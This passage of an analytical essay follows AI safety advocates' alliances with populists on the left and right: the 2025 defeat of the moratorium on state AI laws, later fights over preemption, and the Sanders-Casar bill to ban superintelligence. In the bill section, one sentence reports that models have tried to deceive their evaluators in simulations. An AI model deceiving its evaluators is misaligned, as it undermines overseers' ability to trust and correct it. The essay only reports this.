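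The safety movement can also embarrass its own allies. A former Biden official told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs [effective altruists] are the devil", while Silicon Valley sees them as only slightly to the right of Elizabeth Warren. A union leader who works with a safety group may have to explain the group's links to billionaires and to Anthropic, just as a safety group may have to explain an alliance with Bannon.

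Safety advocates have debated online whether to court national conservatives, the part of the right closest to Bannon on AI. Supporters said allies needn't agree about everything. One was happy to work with anyone who wanted to stop the development of human-level AI, whatever their reasons. Another said conservatives had far more power at the time than people who worry about fairness and bias. A critic replied that the fairness camp shares more of the safety movement's positions. He argued that the movement could consistently ally with both groups, with neither, or with only the one that agrees with it more, but that allying with only the one that agrees less suggests a political bias.

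The demand for a single standard is right, but the standard should count power as well as agreement. A conservative who agrees with one clause of a safety bill and brings ten Republican votes could decide the result, while a like-minded legislator who already intends to vote for the bill adds nothing to its chances. So power can justify choosing the less like-minded partner, provided the partner really has it. The critic doubted that this wing of the right has such power. He saw it as an occasional tie-breaker, weaker than the pro-technology right and useful mainly in campaigns on a single bill. That role is close to how the vote on the state-law moratorium worked, and it requires much less trust than a lasting alliance.

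### Rules for choosing allies

Advocates have proposed several rules for deciding whom to work with, and these cases show how they might work in practice.

Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI would refuse anyone they expect to foster violence or to use tactics that undermine the movement's longer-term aims. This is reasonable, but it depends on predicting how people will behave. Stop AI's public opposition to violence didn't prevent the lockdown at OpenAI. Moreno-Gama was never an ally, so there was no alliance to refuse. PauseAI also bars its members from any illegal activity. That rule is easier to apply because it concerns conduct, but it can't bind a stranger in a public chat.

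The rule is also easy to apply unevenly. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman over a remark about burning laboratories. In November 2020 Bannon said on his podcast that he would put the heads of government scientist Anthony Fauci and the FBI director on pikes. His spokesperson called this a metaphor. If a safety organisation accepts that explanation from Bannon, it is hard to see why Sherman's was not good enough. One possible answer is that an employee speaks for the organisation in a way that a conference guest does not. An organisation that relies on this distinction should treat violent language from a left-wing guest the same way.

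PauseAI US accepts people who worry about AI for any reason, as long as they support its proposed solutions. By that standard, both Sanders and Bannon could join a campaign for a ban that applied only to American companies. A campaign for a treaty would separate them, because Bannon wants to cut China off. Requiring agreement on policy is useful because it reveals disagreements that a vague slogan would hide. But it doesn't protect the movement from violence, since someone willing to firebomb a house may agree with the whole programme.

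Another suggestion from the online debate is to ask whether a partner's interest in AI will last. One participant thought many national conservatives were mainly annoyed that chatbots' answers conflicted with their views, and would lose interest if the answers changed to match. He was more inclined to trust religious leaders, because he expected them to treat human dignity as a matter of principle. Bannon's position gives some support to the worry about fading interest, since he objects mainly to who controls AI and might lose interest once a president he liked controlled the companies. The test is less useful when the alliance is for a single vote, because the partner only has to stay interested until then.

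Leicht's requirement that the groups stay visibly separate would rule out merging with Stop AI or paying for its campaigns, but would let both groups oppose the same bill. Sanders kept a similar distance from Bannon. This separation worked well when senators voted against the state-law moratorium, because nobody needed to attend the same event. It worked less well at the assembly, because the organiser wanted the audience to notice that the left and the right agreed, which they couldn't do without seeing Sanders and Bannon together.

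## How did a left-right coalition stop the ban on state AI laws?

The 2025 fight over the moratorium on state AI laws is the best test so far of what allies can do while keeping their distance from each other. Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* (The Verge) that the moratorium seemed to have enough votes to pass less than a day before the Senate rejected it 99–1.

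### How the moratorium reached the Senate

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. He drew on a 1998 law that barred state and local taxes on internet transactions, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. Supporters argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules and that Congress needed time to write a single set. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into President Trump's budget bill in May 2025, and the House passed the bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for it, said two weeks later that she hadn't known it contained the moratorium. She threatened to vote no if the bill returned to the House with the moratorium still in it.

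The budget bill offered the moratorium an easier path through the Senate, which can pass such bills by a simple majority, while most others need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. However, everything in a budget bill has to affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal money. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he first proposed barring states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband fund. He later limited the penalty to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Many insiders still expected the Senate's parliamentarian to rule the moratorium out, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, but she allowed it.

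Tying the moratorium to broadband money got it past the parliamentarian but also created more opponents. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) says that groups quickly warned states that all $42 billion could be at risk. Rural Republican states had the most to lose. Montana's share was worth 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York.

Letters against the moratorium arrived throughout June. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a list published by opponents on the committee, quotes 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers, 140 civil society groups and the conservative Heritage Foundation. The committee's earlier list, *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, shows that opponents had different reasons. The Teamsters union objected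 on behalf of workers, the Institute for Family Studies was worried about pornographic deepfakes, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought ten years was far too long when AI was changing so fast.

The House text already contained the moratorium, so opponents needed a majority of senators to remove it, which meant all 47 Democrats and four of the 53 Republicans. By late June they had three Republicans who were likely to join them: Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Rand Paul and Josh Hawley. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Hawley went on Steve Bannon's podcast and vowed to get the provision removed.

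### The last two days

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn made a deal with Cruz to shorten the proposed moratorium from ten years to five and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. She cared especially about Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI tools that copy a musician's voice. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, she also thought the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act.

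The exemptions covered only state laws that did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. At 9:55 that night, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* that the ELVIS Act applies almost entirely to AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. They concluded that the deal would most likely fail to protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which Transformer counts among the AI safety groups. The R Street Institute disagreed, arguing in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that the new text simply named more kinds of exempt law.

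At eight on Monday morning, the conservative activist Mike Davis phoned Bannon, who had thought the matter was settled. Davis told him the compromise was worse than the original and asked for the first hour of Bannon's show, *War Room*. They spent much of the day telling viewers to call their senators. Bannon called Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she backed out of the deal. Meanwhile, advocacy groups sent LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders, and more than 130 organisations, many of them children's groups, signed a letter against the deal.

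At about six that evening Bannon announced on air that Blackburn had changed her mind. She confirmed it two hours later. At nine she and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, filed an amendment to remove the moratorium, which Cantwell had been campaigning against for weeks. Susan Collins of Maine then signed on, which gave them a fourth Republican.

Trump could still have rescued the moratorium by telling Republicans to vote for it. Its supporters expected a statement from him at one in the morning, but none came. Davis says he had urged the president to stay neutral. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports his claim that the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, were urging Trump to back the moratorium. Shortly after four, 99 senators, including Cruz, voted to strip it, and only Thom Tillis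 of North Carolina voted to keep it.

Nguyen takes the 52 Republican votes as a display of the populists' power. Neil Chilson, who supported the moratorium, disagrees. Zvi quotes him in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* as saying that it was "a really close win" for the opponents, and that Republican leaders, knowing they had lost, arranged a unanimous vote to reunite the party before the vote on the whole bill. Chilson has a reason to make the defeat look narrow, but the number of named Republican rebels supports him. The opponents needed four, Collins was the fourth, and Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* adds only Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Without the arranged vote, the coalition may have won by only one or two votes.

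### Who made the difference?

More people credit Bannon and Davis with the reversal than credit anyone else. Republican staffers and conservative lobbyists told Nguyen that the pair were entirely responsible for it. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which had itself lobbied against the moratorium, said it happened basically the way they described. Blackburn's spokesperson disputed that Bannon had persuaded her, though a senator would rarely admit to that.

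Their phone campaign was probably not decisive by itself. Davis says 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times, an average of about 90 contacts per senator. Davis's access to Trump may have mattered more, but the president had other reasons to keep quiet. Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025) reported that his aides were split, partly over whether states could still protect children on social media. In Maxwell School's *Zhang Weighs In on the AI Moratorium Defeat in MIT Technology Review*, the political scientist Baobao Zhang suggests that the administration may have been willing to lose the moratorium to pass the rest of the bill by 4 July. But *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" that night.

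The governors and attorneys general probably made it much safer for Republicans to oppose the ban. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who led the governors' letter, had been Trump's press secretary, so it was hard to call a senator who agreed with her disloyal to the party. The unions had less room to change the result because most Democrats would have opposed a provision in Trump's bill anyway, though union pressure may have helped keep all 47 together.

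Child-safety groups raised the issue that decided Blackburn's vote. She accepted a moratorium that she thought exempted laws protecting children and artists, then rejected it after deciding that it didn't. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies argues in Compact that the opposition grew out of a movement that had already won dozens of state laws against social media, smartphones and online pornography. His institute, which opposed the moratorium, found in a June poll that voters were against it by 3 to 1 and Trump voters by 2 to 1.

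The safety groups mattered mainly as organisers. Encode AI had co-led a letter from 140 children's-safety organisations, which Blackburn shared, and Americans for Responsible Innovation publicised the letter against the compromise. Transformer wrote that Blackburn may not have changed her mind without these groups and LawAI. That seems right about the letters, but it is less clear that she needed LawAI to find the loophole, because others found it too. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* quotes the AFL-CIO and Public Citizen objecting to the same clause, and Bannon and Davis warning of a loophole the size of a semi-truck. Still, LawAI was very quick, which was valuable because the deal lasted only about a day.

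The safety groups also won by talking about issues other than catastrophic risk. None of the statements on the committee's lists mentions extinction or losing control of AI, and Encode's is about deepfake pornography and fraud. Zvi noticed that hardly anyone raised catastrophic risk publicly, though the podcaster Joe Rogan did. Greene did too, tweeting that she would not vote for "skynet and the rise of the machines". Transformer therefore calls the vote a victory for anti-tech groups more than for AI safety, and bets that a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047 would have passed.

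The vote left California and New York free to regulate advanced AI, and California's SB 53 became law three months later. But the moratorium might not have stopped either state. Obsolete read its last version as binding only states that took money from the new $500 million fund, which a rich state could have refused. Cantwell believed the Commerce Department could pressure states by threatening the rest of their broadband money. If she was right, the safety movement gained a lot from the vote. Otherwise it gained mainly in poorer states, which were less likely to regulate advanced AI anyway.

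### Agreeing on what to oppose

"It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, said after the vote. She said in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era* that it was harder to say what they did want.

One reason is that the partners could defend state laws without agreeing on what those laws should say. If states can still legislate, Tennessee can protect singers, Texas can protect children and California can regulate advanced models. A Texan conservative who dislikes California's rules can live with them more easily than with a national version. A federal replacement needs a single text, which each partner will compare with the state laws they already have. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who fought the moratorium, wants a limited federal law on national security and interstate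 commerce. Bannon says he objects to "completely unregulated AI driven by four people". A union wants protection for its members. A bill could address all of these, but any clause that attracts one partner could make another leave.

Blocking the moratorium also took fewer votes than passing a safety law would. Opponents needed 51 senators for one night, while an ordinary law needs the House, usually 60 senators, and the president's signature. Zvi concluded that blocking a bill and passing one call for different arguments as well as different coalitions. People opposing a terrible bill can point out every fault in it, including faults they don't much care about, but he thinks people who want to pass a good bill have to explain what it is for. One commenter drew the opposite lesson, that safety advocates should fill their bills with other people's priorities. The vote can't show who is right,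 because nobody was trying to pass a safety law.

Even a blocking coalition can break up if its opponents offer the right concession. Blackburn left this one for about a day, and might not have returned if Cruz's exemptions had been better drafted.

### Losing in Congress and using the executive

Cruz said in September that his idea was "not at all dead". In November House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as a bill it must pass, and Trump publicly backed preemption the next day. But the opposition had grown since the spring, when about 140 organisations signed Demand Progress' letter. Its *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) announced a new letter from more than 250. UnHerd (2025) put Governors Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, and Ron DeSantis, a Republican, in the same coalition. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise,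 conceded that the defence bill wasn't the best place for the measure. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credited the defeat to the same mixture of child-safety groups, Bannon's wing of the right, safety advocates and the left.

Nine days after Scalise gave up, Trump signed his executive order. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states, required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and made states with such laws ineligible for part of the broadband money.

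The Senate vote could not prevent this because it didn't create a law. Blackburn and Cantwell's amendment, whose operative text was "Strike section 40012," removed a proposed ban on enforcing state laws, but it didn't forbid the president to sue states or put conditions on grants. Congress would have to pass a statute to do that, and if Trump vetoed it, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. The coalition had a bare majority in one chamber, at least before Republican leaders told everyone to vote the same way.

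An executive order is also weaker than a statute. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, argues that the president can't block state laws by order alone. Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which opposes preemption, but Chilson, who supports it, agrees in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that the authority ultimately lies with Congress. Agencies have been slow to carry out the order. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found in May that the Commerce Department's list had stalled, along with related work at two other agencies. One of them, the Federal Trade Commission, asked for comments in July on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules.

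The executive branch may still be able to weaken state laws without winning in court. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the Act with a law based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, complained that this removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have caused the change, but a state that wants to avoid an expensive case has a reason to soften its law.

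### Narrower offers

The White House's next proposal was better designed to divide the coalition. Its legislative framework of March 2026 asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. States would keep their general laws protecting children and consumers, and local authorities would still decide where data centres go, according to the Los Angeles Times's *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). These exceptions offered something to parents and to opponents of data centres, but states would lose the power that matters most for catastrophic risk. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* reported a plan to attach preemption of state AI laws to a package of children's online safety bills.

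The proposal is close to the one that Transformer had bet would pass. Blackburn was friendlier this time, calling it a roadmap and welcoming the discussion, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). But the proposal had not become law by the end of November. Unlike the moratorium, it probably needed Democratic votes in the Senate, so its failure doesn't show that the coalition would have held together if Republicans could have passed it alone.

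In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published their draft Great American AI Act, which paired preemption with federal safety rules. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but not how people use it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The partners mostly stayed together on this draft. More than 130 groups signed the letter against it, and Encode AI joined Americans for Responsible Innovation, Demand Progress, Public Citizen and a local chapter of the progressive group Indivisible in a petition urging Trahan not to co-sponsor a ban on state AI laws.

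The November midterms then changed who will write the next version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking another bill she wrote with Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws with weaker rules than the bill's. Lawyers call this "floor preemption". Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, so they can block a vote on a broad ban on state laws. But they will be four senators short of overcoming a filibuster and far short of overriding a veto.

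A federal floor also leaves room for argument about which state laws are stronger than the federal one. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which an industry representative still wanted one consistent standard for all fifty states. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest protections that states have passed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, wanted states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He opposes broad preemption and is reintroducing his bill to make AI companies publish safety protocols, but dividing responsibility this way would leave catastrophic risks to Congress, which has not yet legislated on them.

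## Has the left-right coalition passed any safety law?

The left-right coalition had not produced any law by early December 2026. Since the Senate vote of July 2025, people from the left and the right have signed two joint statements about AI and spoken at the same conference, and some on the right have written to the president. The legislatures of California and New York passed safety bills in 2025, but both did so before the coalition published its first joint demand.

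### From a statement to a demand

That first demand was the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence of October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Modern Diplomacy's *Bannon, Tech Icons Join Call to Halt Superintelligent AI Development* lists among the signatories the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The statement didn't specify which government should impose the ban or how to enforce it, which made it easier for people with very different politics to sign. Many in the industry and the US government dismissed such bans as alarmist, and no government backed the statement.

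The institute then tried to recruit organisations as well as famous people. In early January 2026 it brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans. The leaders didn't know who else was coming until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which retells a report by The Verge. The organisers deliberately left out the AI companies, whose executives had attended the institute's best-known conference in 2017.

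The meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the institute released in March. Its signatories on the left included the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the Writers Guild and Progressive Democrats of America. The Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders also signed, as did Bannon, Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser. So did Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute. She comes from the AI ethics camp, which has often been hostile to talk of extinction.

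The declaration sets out five principles. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) summarises it as a call to protect human agency, avoid concentrations of power and hold companies accountable. Signing it didn't commit anyone to a particular bill, and the organisers called it a starting point for a larger coalition.

The most specific request came from the right alone. By mid-May 2026, Humans First had organised an open letter asking President Trump to require safety testing of frontier models before release by executive order. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Bannon, Amy Kremer of Humans First, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and dozens of pastors and regional activists among the signatories. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute,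 both safety organisations, also signed. The letter warned that AI could help people design biological weapons or break into critical infrastructure, and compared the proposed testing to controls on nuclear material and the certification of aircraft.

In June, Trump signed an order that allows companies to share frontier models with the government before releasing them. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the process as voluntary, so the letter's signatories got a form of testing, but not the mandatory testing they had asked for. We can't tell whether the letter influenced the order.

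The left rejoined the coalition at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. Scripps News reports that the speakers included Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, the Texas Republican Chip Roy, the teachers' union president Randi Weingarten and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. Bernie Sanders used his speech to promote a bill to ban superintelligence, but he had announced it twelve days earlier, so the assembly did not produce the bill.

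Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition. The coalition has more than 50 member organisations on four continents and plans to work with "middle powers", meaning countries other than the United States and China. In Britain, the closest comparison is probably ControlAI's campaign, which collects endorsements from lawmakers rather than uniting unions, churches and populists. Safety advocates influenced the EU's AI Act mostly by working directly with policymakers.

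### What the partners disagree about

Sanders and Bannon both told the assembly that a few oligarchs should not decide the future of AI. Sanders wants Congress to pass a law, but Bannon wants his followers to press Trump to act alone. "This is not legislation; this has to be executive action," Bannon said.

An executive order needs only Trump's agreement, but he calls the warnings about AI a "hoax", and the next president could rescind the order. A statute would last longer, but Congress would have to pass it, and Trump could veto it.

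Sanders and Bannon disagree more deeply about China. The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment* reports that Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wants to "quarantine" China's AI sector by cutting off its access to advanced chips, barring Chinese nationals from American AI laboratories and keeping Chinese entities out of American capital markets. Both men cite Cold War precedents, Sanders the arms treaties Reagan signed with Gorbachev and Bannon the containment of the Soviet Union.

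Sanders's bill also provides for export controls, so a law that only restricted chips might suit both him and Bannon. But Sanders wants restrictions as part of an effort to reach an agreement with China, while Bannon rejects negotiation. A treaty would also need inspections that both countries accept, which would be hard to arrange if they had expelled each other's researchers.

The disagreements don't simply divide the left from the right. Steinhauser, a conservative, has called for Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal, which puts him closer to Sanders than to Bannon on China. But he did not endorse Sanders's ban, telling Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary" (*AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

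Bannon also distrusts the companies' requests for regulation. He told the assembly that they were using the crisis to create "a moat, a cartel". He might oppose a licensing law because the companies supported it, whereas many safety advocates would consider their support helpful.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House the next day. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

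The sponsors narrowed the definition of superintelligence while preparing the bill. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released with the announcement on 3 September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably already meet that description. By 23 September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, a system had to exceed human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover less general systems capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the government.

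The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. Casar says the aim is to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The deception clause could apply broadly, since models have reportedly tried to deceive their evaluators in simulations.

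The pause would generally apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. According to the Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released, until the new department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. Depending on the exceptions, this could even stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous fault.

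Leicht gave this same threshold as an example of a demand that goes out of date, but the bill lets the department's secretary adjust it every year. A secretary could lower it as training becomes more efficient, but one who disliked the law could raise it.

After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems, even ones they never release, and get approval before deploying them. People who recklessly break some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that, under what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property.

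The sponsors present the pause as holding companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology became too dangerous for their safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), supporters include a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team and a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the current path will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe".

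The bill is good evidence that politicians on the populist left will sponsor a law aimed directly at preventing extinction, but weaker evidence that allying with populists persuaded them. Casar had become worried by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues about extinction without appealing to concerns about jobs or electricity bills.

The bill was still in committee in November, with the Senate version in the Commerce Committee and the House version in the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, but TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders will revive his in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, another original sponsor, wants the bill's measures at the top of their agenda from "day 1".

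Even if every Democratic senator supported the bill, it would need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. It would then need Trump's signature, and he told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". The conservative partners could help here, but the best known of them wants executive action and another thinks the bill goes too far.

A smaller bill might have a better chance of passing. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that a pause, a regulator and a permanent ban are separate requests. The conservatives asked for mandatory pre-release checks in their letter to Trump, and the progressives did so in the bill's approval process. A law limited to those checks would do less about superintelligence, but it would match what people on both sides have put in writing.

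In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bipartisan safety bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would fine violators at least $1 million a day. But Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists cosponsors from only two states, Connecticut and Tennessee, and only one from the 28-member committee that has the bill. It was still in that committee in June 2026. The Steinhausers, who support incremental bills and data centre protests, told Shapira that this sort of coalition-building is necessary and will lead to the regulation of superintelligence, but the bill has not yet had a vote.

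### Who passed the state laws?

The existing safety laws are state laws, and the best known are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Encode, which worked on both, gives most of the credit to a few determined legislators. The timing supports this account. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and SB 53 became law at the end of September, weeks before the superintelligence statement. Humans First did not appear publicly until February 2026.

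The alliance against the state-law moratorium may still have helped, since without it Congress might have discouraged states from enforcing such laws. But keeping states free to legislate is different from getting a particular bill passed, and there is little sign that populists or unions were decisive in either state. In California, the actors' union had supported the stronger SB 1047, and Governor Newsom vetoed it anyway. Illinois has a third law of this kind, SB 315, but it is unclear who was decisive there.

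Humans First's early campaign for a state law went badly. In March 2026 it supported the Florida AI Bill of Rights, a proposal by Governor Ron DeSantis that would require a parent's permission for children to have accounts with companion chatbots. Spitfire News reports that the bill passed the state senate, but House Speaker Daniel Perez said he would not hold a vote on it. Kremer led a group to his office to demand one.

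The bill also shows how hard it can be to find a common demand even on child safety. At a Humans First town hall in Manhattan the same month, almost everyone raised a hand when an organiser asked who was worried about mass surveillance. Spitfire News argues that the Florida bill would probably have required adults to prove their age by uploading identity documents, which is a form of mass surveillance. The organisers mentioned their support for the bill only briefly.

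### Does funding make public anger look fake?

In September 2025, before Humans First existed, Leicht predicted that if safety funders pay to build a popular movement, politicians will start to dismiss public support for regulation, even support that would have existed without the funding.

His argument depends on what politicians infer about voters from activists. If 5,000 people join an anti-AI group, a legislator has little interest in their votes alone, but she may take the group as a sign that many more voters feel the same way. The group is much weaker evidence of that if a funder recruited its members.

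Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose the legislator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that her voters care strongly about AI. Without outside money, a group of this size has a 60% chance of forming if they do care and a 10% chance if they don't. Seeing the group should then raise her estimate to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. If funders can create a group almost anywhere, and the chances become 90% and 70%, the same group should raise her estimate to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%. Leicht fears that she will apply the lower figure to every group, because she can't tell which ones had outside money.

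The argument is weaker when she has other evidence. A funder can't easily fake a Gallup poll or a town's vote on a data centre, and there is far more of this evidence now than when Leicht was writing. But she can learn little from polls about who will come to meetings or punish a politician for a vote, so organised groups are still useful evidence, provided she believes they are real.

Humans First is a good test of Leicht's prediction because it calls itself a grassroots organisation. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), a hostile article, cites a Fox News review of incorporation records that list Center for AI Safety staff as the group's first employees. It also cites an NBC News report that the Center lent the group its start-up money. The Center has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving.

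The group's public organisers were more varied. Joe Allen left his job as a correspondent for Bannon's *War Room* to help start the group. Kremer ran its conservative outreach, and a local Republican official led its Florida branch. Alex McCoy ran its outreach to the left. All three organisers who spoke at the Manhattan town hall had backgrounds in left-wing organising. They asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from 11 AI companies, including Anthropic, although it is a major funder of safety groups' political campaigns.

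When Spitfire News asked who funded Humans First, an organiser said that the Center for AI Safety had originally incubated it. According to its website, the group had since become independent and applied for nonprofit status. The organiser was honest about the group's origins but didn't say who was funding it by then.

Opponents used the connection much as Leicht had expected. In March 2026 The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, called Humans First a fake grassroots group that effective altruists had built to infiltrate the right. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared the story and called the group "a censorship power play" in a post that had more than 21 million views. Elon Musk called the findings "troubling". The group's letter to Trump came after this, so people in the White House already had a reason to dismiss it. But Trump had already opposed such rules,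 and he might well have refused a letter from a group with no links to safety funders.

In April the group stopped trying to represent both sides. The Dossier reports that Kremer became the group's chair, that the group would now work only with conservatives, and that its progressive staff would leave to form their own organisation. If the change was meant to make the group look more authentically conservative, it didn't entirely succeed, because the group's website listed a chapter of the Illinois Green Party as a local organiser for a day of protests in July, and some protesters in California carried signs against ICE. Footage from five of the protests reportedly showed few people.

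Humans First was partly astroturf. A safety organisation started it and lent it money, so calling it "grassroots" is misleading. But the 50 or so people at the Manhattan town hall seem to have had real worries of their own. They included an engineering student concerned about entry-level jobs and a therapist whose patients were taking their dilemmas to chatbots. The low turnout in July also suggests that the money had not attracted many people.

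The industry's side has done something similar. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that Build American AI, which the super PAC Leading the Future helps to fund, spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect at least 500,000 supporters, or roughly a dollar each. Build American AI calls them grassroots advocates too. But the industry also has lobbyists and campaign money, so it would lose less if politicians stopped believing in grassroots groups.

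The more serious part of Leicht's prediction, that suspicion would spread to people who had not been paid, has not clearly come true. By September, members of Congress were asking safety advocates for meetings, and Democrats with presidential ambitions were competing to propose AI rules. That summer's hacking incidents and resignations gave politicians a reason to take public concern seriously, regardless of who had funded Humans First. Without those events, the accusation might have done more damage.

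Leicht wants safety funders to keep a clear distance from movement-building. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups are badly underfunded and need money within weeks, because there may be little time left to slow AI down. Gates used to run such a group and may favour them, but the urgency is a fair objection to Leicht's position if dangerous systems are close. Funders could reduce the harm by announcing their grants from the start and telling the groups not to call themselves grassroots, which would leave opponents less to expose. By Leicht's reasoning, though, even openly funded crowds would impress legislators less than crowds that nobody had paid to organise.

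## Does allying with populists make AI safety a partisan cause?

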